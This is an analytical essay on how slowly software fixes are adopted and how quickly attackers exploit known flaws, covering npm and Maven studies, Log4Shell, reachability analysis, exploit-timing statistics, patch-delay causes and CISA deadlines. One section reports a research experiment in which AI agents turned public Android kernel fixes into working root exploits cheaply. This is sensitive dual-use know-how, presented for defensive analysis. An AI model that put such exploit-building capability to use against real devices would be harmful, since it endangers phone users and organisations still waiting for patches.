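Version ranges should help fixes spread faster in npm, but many packages still depend on vulnerable versions. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,077,946 packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability in their direct or transitive dependencies. As in Maven, a few flaws account for much of the problem. Half of the 2.15 million vulnerable dependencies in the study came from 23 CVEs.

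A fix was available for 83.1% of the vulnerabilities before they were published in a public database and for another 9.7% afterwards, while 7.1% had no fix. The median fix came 19 days before publication. Maintainers often keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, and that alone would put most fixes before publication. These fixes were not necessarily quick, since half of the flaws took at least 59 months to fix after the first vulnerable version appeared.

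Robinson and colleagues conclude that slow adoption, rather than slow publication of fixes, is a primary cause of prolonged exposure. This is plausible, because many packages in their data relied on vulnerable versions even though fixes usually existed. But they counted packages at only one point in time, which doesn't show how long each had gone without a fix. They rely on earlier work for evidence that adoption is slow, including a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues in which 64.1% of dependencies were more than a year out of date. They leave measuring the adoption lag in npm to future research. Their sample also comes from the whole registry, so it may include many packages with few or no users.

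### Log4Shell after four years

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write log messages. Log4j treated certain text in a message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer, so an attacker could run code on a server by getting it to log a specially written username or web request. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and the maintainers released a fixed version within days. According to figures cited in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023), the flaw affected about 35,000 Java projects and, through them, some 8% of the Maven ecosystem.

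Sonatype found that about 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of vulnerable versions. That is roughly 40 million downloads, or more than 42 million according to its 2026 report. The vulnerable share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States. The overall share has fallen from the 40% Sonatype found in 2022, but SC Magazine UK's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* also gives 13% for 2024, so progress seems to have stalled.

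Sonatype counts downloads, so SC Magazine UK is wrong to describe the 2024 figure as a share of active installations. A build server that starts empty and rebuilds one program 200 times a day may download Log4j 200 times. A company that installed a vulnerable version in 2021 and has never rebuilt its program downloads nothing, though it is still exposed. The 13% therefore reflects how often developers build with vulnerable versions, not how many machines are at risk. Sonatype's 2026 report also gives a figure of 619 million downloads of unsupported Log4j versions in 2025. That is about twice its total for all Log4j downloads, so the figure is best ignored unless Sonatype counted different packages.

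Counts of applications come closer to measuring exposure, but they vary. Two years after disclosure, the security company Veracode found the original flaw, Log4Shell, in 2.8% of 38,278 applications that used Log4j, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. Another 3.8% used version 2.17.0, which fixes Log4Shell but not every later flaw. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites data from Contrast Security, which found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications in late 2024. Each company has data only on its own customers, and the two may count different Log4j flaws. Veracode's 2.8% is the more relevant figure for Log4Shell.

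Sonatype blames the slow adoption of fixes on pinned versions that developers copy from one service to the next, and on transitive dependencies that no team feels responsible for. Incompatible upgrades don't fully explain the delay. Getting the fix for JDOM2, a Java library for XML files, required only an upgrade from version 2.0.6 to 2.0.6.1, yet 2.0.6 still made up 57.73% of downloads in 2025, four years after the fix.

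### Does the flawed code ever run?

All these counts treat a project as exposed if it includes a vulnerable version. One objection is that this exaggerates the danger, because most programs use only a small part of each library. If the booking app uses the parser only to read dates, a flaw in how the parser handles web addresses may be harmless to it. Developers who are slow to adopt a fix would then often be using their time sensibly.

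Reachability analysis tests this with a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. The analyst marks the flawed functions, usually the ones the fix changed, and searches for a path to them from the program's own code. If a path exists, the flaw is reachable, but an attacker may still be unable to exploit it, for example because the program never passes outside data along that path.

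Mir and colleagues looked for call paths to vulnerable code in the dependencies of about 3 million package versions published on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022. About 1.1 million had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, and only 31% of these had one in a direct dependency. Only 1.2% of the 1.1 million had a path to the vulnerable code, even though the researchers counted every function that outside code could call as a possible starting point, which should make paths easier to find.

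Smaller studies also found that most vulnerable dependencies are unreachable, though by smaller margins. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) examined 121 vulnerabilities that scanners had reported in 12 popular Go projects, and 31 remained after reachability analysis. The researchers chose Go because its vulnerability database names the affected functions. Most advisories elsewhere do not, so someone has to identify the functions by hand or work them out from the fix. *FIKA* (2026) covers seven modules from two Java projects. The scanner Semgrep had left the reachability of 95 vulnerabilities in these modules undetermined, counting each module separately. The researchers found only ten places where the modules called the affected code.

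These results depend on the call graph being complete. If a link is missing, any code reached only through that link looks unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked this in *When Static Reachability Says No* by running two Python programs and recording which functions they executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph had marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Many of the missing links were calls that the analysis could not follow, such as calls to a function or class that the program passes around as a value. In asciinema, restoring four links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

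These error rates are not typical, because the researchers picked programs in which the automatic call graph disagreed with one built by hand. They also tested the programs' own code rather than their libraries. But a path to a flawed library starts in the program's own code, so the same kind of gap could hide a real danger. The researchers also cite work by Imtiaz and colleagues on OpenMRS, a medical records system. Static analysis had classed some of its dependencies as unused, but the system's own tests ran the vulnerable code behind 11 of the alerts.

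Even if Mir and colleagues had missed nine out of every ten affected packages with a real path to the flawed code, the true share would be 12%, and most of the packages would still never call that code. A count of vulnerable dependencies is therefore a poor estimate of how many programs an attacker could exploit. However, the average can't be used to judge a particular flaw. Log4Shell was so dangerous because it was triggered by logging, which is what programs use Log4j for, and they often log text from outsiders. A "not reachable" result is a reasonable basis for fixing other flaws first, but a weak one for never fixing the flaw in question, especially since the next change to the program may add the missing call.

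Hasan and colleagues did not check reachability, so the median lag of 85.6 days covers both projects that ran the flawed code and projects that only included it. Developers may have updated sooner when their project ran the flawed code. Researchers could test this by running a reachability analysis on the 1,677 adoptions and comparing the lags of the two groups.

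## Estimating when attackers start using a known vulnerability

A late fix does harm only if attackers reach the machine first, and estimates of how soon they arrive vary even more than estimates of patching speed. Three security companies report averages of minus 7, 5 and 120 days for 2025. As with patching speed, much of the difference comes from what each company counts.

### Choosing the clock

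Analysts can measure time to exploit from the date the fix appears in a public code repository, the date the maintainers publish the fixed release, or the date someone discloses the vulnerability. For the fictional library in the first section's table, these dates were 10, 15 and 16 March. Suppose an attacker read the merged change and attacked on 14 March. That is 4 days after the change became public, but 1 day before the fixed release and 2 days before disclosure. Measuring from either of the last two dates would give a negative time to exploit and class the flaw as a zero-day, even though the attacker learned about it from the fix.

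Analysts can measure the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to a working exploit, to the first attack on anyone or to the start of mass attacks. Attackers had a working exploit for the Apache Struts flaw within 3 days of its disclosure in March 2017, and the theft from Equifax began after 67 days. Some analysts measure to the date when CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA started the catalogue only in late 2021, so this method would give more than four and a half years for the Struts flaw.

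None of these dates marks the start of mass attacks, which an analyst could establish only with records from many victims. The start of mass attacks probably matters most to a clinic or town council that no attacker has singled out, while a company like Equifax has to worry about the first working exploit.

### What the 2025 figures count

The figure of minus 7 days is an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, of the mean time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 for 2024. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023.

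VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits, measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 884 flaws, of any age, whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day of CVE publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. The median time was 120 days for the 2025 group and 80 days for the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

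The 5-day figure is a median from the security company Rapid7. Its *Accelerating Attack Cycle 2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measures the time from publication to CISA's KEV listing for newly disclosed flaws that score 7 to 10 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. The number of such flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. Because listing a flaw is an administrative decision by CISA, the shorter median could mean that attackers moved faster, that CISA did, or both.

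Much of the difference between 5 days and 120 days comes from the age of the flaws. The counts below are from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). For each period, the first row includes two flaws that had no published CVE record.

| CVE publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
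| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

In 2025, 320 of the 884 flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. Without them, the median would be between 1 and 31 days, much closer to Rapid7's figure.

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. In the table, the share of flaws exploited no later than 31 days after publication hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.6%. The median could have fallen without attackers speeding up, since Garrity also found that the number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months, which gave attackers many more young flaws to choose from.

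### Biases in the averages

These averages leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) found that attackers had used about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks time to exploit, puts the share at roughly 1.5% of all published CVEs. The true share is higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and no list includes every known one. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, counted 1,536 exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue, 4,621 in VulnCheck's and 6,810 in VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on. But even the longest list is only about 1.5 times as long as VulnCheck's, so the true share is probably still a few percent.

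VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, which implies about 35,000 CVEs. Roughly 200 of these, or 0.6%, had known exploitation within 31 days of publication, so "minus 7 days" would be a wrong forecast for more than 99% of new flaws. The risk is much higher for some products. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the 495.

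Zero-days also pull the mean down. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, and they always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it. If five of the ten are zero-days, the mean is 5 days. If seven are, the mean falls to minus 5 days, though an organisation still has 30 days to install the fix for an n-day. A single flaw that attackers used for 350 days before its patch would also lower the mean of 50 flaws by 7 days.

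It is therefore better to measure n-days separately. Mandiant did this for 138 exploited flaws from 2023, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were most likely to start using an n-day within a month of the patch, and had started using nearly all of them within six months. Mandiant found no consistent link between the date a public exploit appeared and the date of the first attack. These n-day figures are more useful than the minus 7 days for judging how quickly to install a fix, but they describe 41 flaws from three years ago.

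Patching still helps when the time to exploit is negative, because more attackers usually follow the first. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch, and three more did so after Microsoft released it in late July 2025, according to Help Net Security. A company that patched on the first day would have been in time for those last three.

Recorded dates of first exploitation are often too late because defenders usually notice an attack after it has begun. This makes attackers look slower than they are. In September 2025 a criminal group emailed users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, claiming to have stolen their documents, but Mandiant found evidence of successful exploitation from August. If defenders notice attacks sooner, the average estimated time to exploitation will fall even if attackers haven't sped up.

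A late starting date has the opposite effect. For flaws it covered in 2024 and 2025, Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found an average of 15.2 days between first disclosure and publication in the National Vulnerability Database. With a gap of that length, an attack 10 days after disclosure would appear to have come about 5 days before disclosure if the database's publication date were used as the starting date. In an interview in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity acknowledged that the reality is more complex than a CVE date. But the headline misstates VulnCheck's finding, because the 29% is a share of exploited flaws, not of all flaws, and it includes attacks on the day of publication.

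### The dispute over the Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, shows the average time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to almost nothing. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*, an article on AI-driven attacks, gives the latest average as under 20 hours, but warns that the data may not be as relevant as it seems.

The figure for 2026 has also changed during the year. It was 1.6 days when Jericho wrote about it in March. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026) gives just over a day, and Gerlach's *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (2026) gives minus 23 hours as of 21 August.

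Jericho's main complaint is that the Zero Day Clock site defined time to exploit in two incompatible ways. One page counted from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. An early version of the Clock also accepted a proof of concept on GitHub as the end point, whereas the later one includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation. Jericho also argues that the site often wrongly uses the CVE date as the disclosure date, which creates false zero-days. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, against 89 in VulnDB. Jericho concludes that the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. Although Jericho has a commercial interest in the argument, because VulnDB competes with the free sources behind the Clock, the conflicting definitions are still a problem.

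The site's description of its method supports Jericho's view of the early years. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number and uses the date CISA added a flaw to its catalogue as a sign of exploitation. For a flaw from 2018, that date is almost three years after the end of 2018 at the earliest. Unless another source supplies an earlier date, the Clock shows a long time to exploit for such a flaw, even if attackers used it within a week.

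The averages for recent years have the opposite problem. They leave out slow cases that haven't happened yet, as Qualys' average repair times did. Suppose attackers always start using a third of exploited flaws on the day of publication, a third after 100 days and a third after 1,000 days. For flaws published in 2018, an analyst now sees all three groups and calculates a mean of 367 days. For flaws published 200 days ago, the analyst sees only the first two groups, and the mean is 50 days. For flaws published 50 days ago, the mean is zero. A chart of these means would fall from about a year to zero even though attackers were no faster.

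Exploitation may still be speeding up, but the Clock's chart can't show by how much, and its forecast of a one-minute average in 2028 has little basis. A fair comparison would follow each year's flaws for the same length of time. Garrity did this by counting flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. The count for the first half of 2026, roughly 200, was in line with 2024 and 2025.

### Turning Android fixes into exploits

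Researchers have to run an experiment to learn how quickly an attacker could exploit a fix with current AI systems, because field data can't show this. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) ran one on the Android kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. Google builds this kernel from Linux, so a fix appears first in the public Linux code. Google then merges it into its own kernel branches, and the phone's maker puts it into a firmware update. The researchers tested whether AI agents could build an exploit from the public fix, and measured how long the same fix took to reach phones.

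They began with every Linux kernel CVE disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026 and narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | CVEs remaining |
|---|---|
| All Linux kernel CVEs in the period | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Could corrupt memory or leak data | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android kernel | 152 |
| An agent triggered the flaw from an ordinary app | 38 |
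| An agent produced a verified exploit | 17 |

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. They received the fix and the kernel's source code, but no advice on how to attack or web search. To succeed, an agent had to build an app that started with ordinary permissions and took full control of the device. A separate program then installed the app on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not access, and checked whether the app could read a protected secret. Another AI model reviewed the 17 successful exploits and confirmed that they all used the intended flaw.

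The median successful exploit took 14.3 agent-hours and cost $321 in model fees. Failed attempts cost more in total than successful ones. Including screening and all failed attempts, the total cost was $28,770, or $1,692 per successful exploit. The researchers limited spending to $1,250 per attempt, and 16 of the 21 failures reached that limit, so a bigger budget would probably have produced more exploits.

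Most of the exploits were reliable, with 15 of the 17 working in at least eight of ten fresh trials. The researchers also had agents adapt nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 attempts succeeded. Moving an exploit to a neighbouring version of the kernel worked for all 17 and cost a median of $32.51, so an attacker who has one exploit can reach more devices cheaply.

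Seven of the 17 flaws had public exploits before the experiment. The agents couldn't look these up, but the model may have seen some of them in training. That would make its results on those seven flaws less impressive, but it could hardly explain its results on the other ten, for which the researchers found no public exploit.

### How long the same fixes took to reach phones

Fixes reached Google's monthly kernel branches in a median of 21.5 days. Like Verizon's 43 days for patching KEVs, this figure covers only completed cases. There were 201 of these, each a pair of a flaw and a branch. Another 196 pairs were still unpatched when the study ended or when Google stopped supporting the branch. With those included, the median is at least 71.4 days.

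The fix took far longer to reach Pixel phones, with a median of 181 days from the Linux fix. This median is based on only eight pairs of a flaw and a phone model, covering six different flaws, because two flaws are counted once for each model. Nine more pairs were still unpatched after a median of 154 days. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and it includes only flaws that the agents had exploited on Google's own phones. But all eight fixes took more than 60 days, and seven took more than 90, so delays of months were common for these flaws.

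The Pixel median falls to 149.5 days when measured from the CVE's publication instead of from the Linux fix. This figure is fairer to compare with the 14.3 hours, because Shehada and Qian chose their fixes from a list of published CVEs. An attacker who wanted to start before a CVE was published would have to pick out the dangerous fixes from more than 200,000 Linux changes in the same period. The researchers estimate that the first AI review of those changes would cost about $14,960, compared with the $749 they spent.

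The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact number of hours. If an attacker needed a month after CVE publication, the median patched phone would still be open to attack for about four more months. A skilled human team might have been that fast even before AI. The agents lower the price and the expertise required, so more attackers could take advantage of a delay that already existed.

Even a public exploit didn't always lead to a quick update. Pixel phones received the fix for one flaw, GhostLock, 62 days after a write-up on using it to attack Android was published. In another case, Google had a fixed kernel branch ready on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an unpatched branch on 15 September, after three firmware releases. Of the Pixel firmware versions in the study, 64.1% shipped with at least one of the 17 flaws after that flaw's CVE had become public.

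### Are attackers already doing this?

Shehada and Qian showed that someone can make these exploits quickly, but they did not look for attacks on real phones. Attackers may prefer easier methods, such as tricking people into giving up a password. The exploits also work only once a malicious app is running on the phone, so an attacker must first persuade the owner to install one or get it running some other way.

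Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* that his team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure and aim it at government customers. This is one company's account of one attack, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Mandiant investigates far more break-ins, and Kutscher writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But that judgment predates GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't rule out a change in 2026.

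In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers first used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after CVE publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. This is consistent with faster exploitation of n-days. However, the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell by about as much as the 1 to 31 day share rose, so part of the change could come from CVE records appearing slightly earlier relative to the attacks. If organisations published some records two days sooner, flaws would move from the first row of the table to the second even if the attacks stayed the same.

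The number of newly exploited flaws also grew more slowly than the number of new CVEs, by 10% compared with 45% over the same six months. Garrity cautions that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after publication, so the count of exploited flaws for 2026 will grow.

None of these counts shows whether the attacker used AI. Researchers could look for its effect by tracking n-days that have no public exploit. Attackers have to write their own exploits for these flaws, so AI should save them the most time. If the delay from fix to first attack shrank much more for these flaws than for those with public exploits, that would be good evidence that attackers were doing what the agents did in the Android experiment.

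## Finding out what holds a fix back

A 60-day lag may come from a server that nobody knew about, a supplier who took 50 days to ship an update, or a manager who would not allow a restart. Writing fixes faster would help only with the supplier. An organisation can usually tell which one caused the lag by comparing dates in records it already keeps.

### Splitting the lag by cause

An analyst can start with one fix and a sample of the machines that needed it, including any still unpatched. For each machine, the analyst notes when each obstacle cleared and assigns every day of the lag to one obstacle. If two obstacles overlap, as when staff test an update while waiting for the next maintenance window, the analyst assigns the shared days to the one that ended later, because removing the other would have saved no time.

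| What held the fix back | Record that reveals it | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the machine existed | Network traffic or purchase records show a machine that is missing from the inventory | Yes, by matching the records, but not if the machine left no trace |
| Nobody knew it was affected | A long gap between the advisory and the first scan result or repair ticket | Yes, by comparing advisories with installed software, including copied code |
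| The supplier had no update | The dates of the library's fixed release and the supplier's update | Partly, by writing the update or a backport, which the supplier must still release |
| Testing | The dates on which the update arrived and the testers signed it off | Yes, by writing and running compatibility tests, unless they need scarce equipment |
| Approval | The request and decision dates in the change log | Barely, because someone with authority must accept the risk |
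| Maintenance window | The approval date and the scheduled start | Barely, because it depends on when the business can tolerate downtime |
| Restart | A program start time earlier than the installation time | Barely, for the same reason |
| Failed installation | An error in the update log, or a later scan that finds the old version | Yes, by diagnosing the error, but not by replacing a broken disk |

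The answers about AI are judgements about the kind of work involved, not results from trials. For example, the fictional server in the first section stayed vulnerable for 55 days after the library's fixed release: 36 days waiting for the product's vendor, 14 for testing, 1 for installation and 4 for the restart. If AI halved the vendor's delay and cut testing to 2 days, the total would fall to 25 days.

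When a company installs updates only during maintenance windows, finishing a step sooner speeds up deployment only if the fix makes an earlier window. Suppose the windows fall on day 28 and day 56. If testing ends on day 24, finishing it two weeks sooner saves no time. If testing ends on day 30, finishing it two days sooner moves installation from day 56 to day 28.

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organisations over four years. Poor coordination was the most prominent cause, and most delays arose while staff were deploying patches. Because the study covered only two organisations in one sector, it can't show what is typical.

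Coordination is harder when the people involved are responsible for different things. Slides by Adam Shostack, a security specialist, describe "huge fights" between IT staff, who are judged on uptime, and security staff, who are judged on break-ins. An IT manager may get a lot of blame for installing a patch that takes down the payroll system, but gets none for delaying it if nothing happens.

### When waiting makes sense

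The IT manager's caution may also be good for the organisation. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argue that administrators who delay are often making a rational choice. When a patch first comes out, nobody knows whether it is faulty. As other people install it, faults come to light, so the risk of unknowingly installing a bad patch falls. Meanwhile attack tools spread, so the risk of a break-in on an unpatched machine rises. Their rule is to patch at the first time t when

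p_fail(t) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a break-in.

Here p_fail(t) is the chance that the patch will cause a failure, and p_breach(t) is the chance that not installing it will lead to a break-in. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a failure, the rule becomes to install the patch when p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). If C is 10, an administrator would install a patch with a 5% chance of causing a failure once the chance of a break-in reached 0.5%.

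To estimate p_fail, the researchers checked 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). The median time until someone announced the problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. The curve of resolved problems leveled off at about 10 days and again at about 30, and the researchers recommended patching at one of those points.

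The researchers based these waits on patch quality alone, without considering the risk of attack, because they had no good data for p_breach. They also warn that the bends in the curve may be due to the small sample. The 18% figure is probably higher than the real risk of serious failure, since vendors revise patches for many reasons. The researchers counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it was harmless until the fourth month, when a later update conflicted with it.

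The rule of patching when the two risks are equal does not always give the lowest total risk, although Beattie and colleagues write that it does. An administrator should keep waiting only while another day removes more patch risk than it adds attack risk. Suppose a bad patch causes 10 hours of work and a break-in causes 100. The chance of an undiscovered fault starts at 16% and halves every 10 days. The chance that attackers have already broken in grows by 0.02 percentage points a day on an internal server and by 0.2 points a day on a public web server. The table gives the expected hours of work.

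| Day of patching | Bad patch | Break-in, internal server | Total, internal server | Break-in, web server | Total, web server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The internal server should wait about 25 days, while the web server should get the patch at once. Under the crossing rule, the web server would wait between five and six days, which would raise the total time lost from about 1.6 hours to about 2.2.

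AI has made the early days riskier for some flaws, as the Android experiment showed, but only about 0.6% of new CVEs had known exploitation within a month. Waiting can therefore still be reasonable for an ordinary flaw on an isolated machine. The benefit of waiting also depends on other people installing the patch early and finding its faults. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

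### CrowdStrike and staged rollout

Automatic updates avoid many of these delays, but they also spread mistakes quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows machines running its Falcon software. The update contained rules for detecting attacks, not a security fix, but it went out automatically, as an urgent fix might. It called for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

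CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, Microsoft estimated. Airlines had to cancel flights, and hospitals had to cancel appointments. Many machines crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover detection files.

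Beattie and colleagues' model treats the cost of a bad patch as a constant for each organisation, but CrowdStrike's customers found that the cost rises steeply when every machine fails at once. A company with 1,000 laptops can repair ten in a morning while everyone else keeps working, but if all of them fail, the repair staff may have lost their own laptops too.

A staged rollout limits this damage by sending the update to a small group first and stopping if machines crash. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged rollouts for these files. The method also solves the problem in the footnote, because the supplier chooses who goes first instead of relying on volunteers.

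Releasing a fix in stages need not add much delay. If 1% of machines get the fix on day 0, another 9% on day 1 and the rest on day 2, the average wait is 1.9 days, far less than the 10 or 30 days that Beattie and colleagues recommend. But a two-day rollout will reveal only faults that show up quickly, such as crashes. In the 2002 data, half of the problems took more than 17 days to surface. Suppliers now collect crash reports automatically and should find many faults sooner, but a bug that affects only year-end accounting may still go unnoticed until December.

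### Waiting out malicious releases

A new release can also contain an attack. On 31 March 2026, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. These added a dependency that installed a trojan, which gave the attacker remote access to the machine. Projects that installed new releases immediately were the most exposed.

A cooldown guards against this by making an update tool ignore a release until it is a few days old. GitHub added the option to Dependabot in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the 92 adoptions with an identifiable motive, 83 were at least partly for security, and 43 were responses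 to a warning from an automated security checker. Many of the maintainers who responded to a warning may have accepted the checker's advice without weighing the delay themselves.

Most adopters chose one delay for everything, although repositories can set a separate cooldown for each package system, such as npm or Maven. In the study, 64% of the general delays were seven days. Only five repositories exempted particular packages, including some cryptographic libraries for which the maintainers wanted fixes immediately.

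Cooldowns conflict with fast patching because a new release could be an urgent fix or a trojan, and a project often can't tell which on the first day. After the study period, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for ordinary version updates but left security updates immediate. That works when maintainers publish an advisory along with the fix. But Dependabot treats silent fixes, which were common in the Maven study by Hasan and colleagues, as ordinary updates, so the cooldown delays them too. Attackers who read the code changes then get a few extra days to exploit the vulnerability.

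For most projects this delay probably matters little. Three days is short compared with the lags of weeks or months in that study, where even projects with Dependabot's version updates took a median of about ten days. A project that already updates daily would notice the cooldown more. The benefit is harder to judge, because Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether cooldowns kept out any malicious releases. Someone could estimate it by checking how many past malicious releases the registries removed within three days, and how many within seven. Unlike the wait for faulty patches, a cooldown can still work if every project uses one, because security firms can scan a release without running it in a live product.

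Cooldowns also give people time to find ordinary bugs. Renovate, a rival to Dependabot, introduced a similar option in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, and a withdrawal could break programs that already used it. Tanaka and colleagues cite studies of Maven in which even minor releases broke dependent programs, so a small version change is not a good reason to skip testing.

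### Restarts and temporary mitigations

Live patching can remove the wait for a restart. It loads the corrected function into memory and redirects calls from the old function to the new one while the program keeps running. This suits a fix that adds a missing length check. It is much harder when the fix changes how the program arranges its data, because the data already in memory has the old arrangement. Microsoft's version for Windows, called hotpatching, still needs a restart about every three months.

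An organisation can also run several copies of a service and restart them one at a time, so that users notice nothing. This requires spare machines and software designed to share the work between them. AI may help programmers adapt the software, but a hospital with only one scanner must still stop using it while it restarts.

If the patch has to wait, staff can use a temporary mitigation. AI could draft a firewall rule within minutes of disclosure, but the rule may also block legitimate users, so it needs some of the same testing and approval as a patch. Mitigations save the most time when the supplier has no update, because customers can apply them on their own authority.

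### Directive 26-04

Governments can shorten the argument over approval by setting deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, the June 2026 directive for US civilian agencies, bases them on the four factors from the first section: public exposure, KEV status, automation and total control. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of these factors in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The combinations reduce to six rules.

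| Is the flaw a KEV? | Other factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Two or three | 3 days, plus a check for intruders if the flaw gives total control |
| Yes | None or one | 14 days |
| No | All three | 3 days |
| No | Public exposure and one other | 14 days |
| No | Public exposure alone, or automation without exposure | 60 days |
| No | Total control alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

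Three factors are therefore enough to trigger the three-day deadline, so an agency can't wait for attacks to begin if a flaw has all the other factors. The Struts flaw behind the Equifax breach would probably have qualified on the day it was disclosed.

Taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For an automatable flaw that gives total control, the deadline goes from 3 days to 60, unless the flaw is a known exploited vulnerability (KEV). In that case it stays at 3 days, because attackers who get into the network another way could still use the flaw.

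CISA publishes its assessment of three of the factors for every CVE, which should help agencies decide more quickly what is urgent. Each agency must work out for itself which machines are exposed, so the directive also orders agencies to identify and tag them. Otherwise, an agency with a poor inventory could appear to meet every deadline while an unlisted server stayed open to attack.

Checking a machine for intruders can delay its patch. Restarting the machine erases evidence in its memory, so CISA tells agencies to collect that evidence before installing critical patches and to finish both within 24 hours of the KEV listing, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance. AI could help analyse the evidence, but an agency still needs staff who can get to the machine and are allowed to take it offline.

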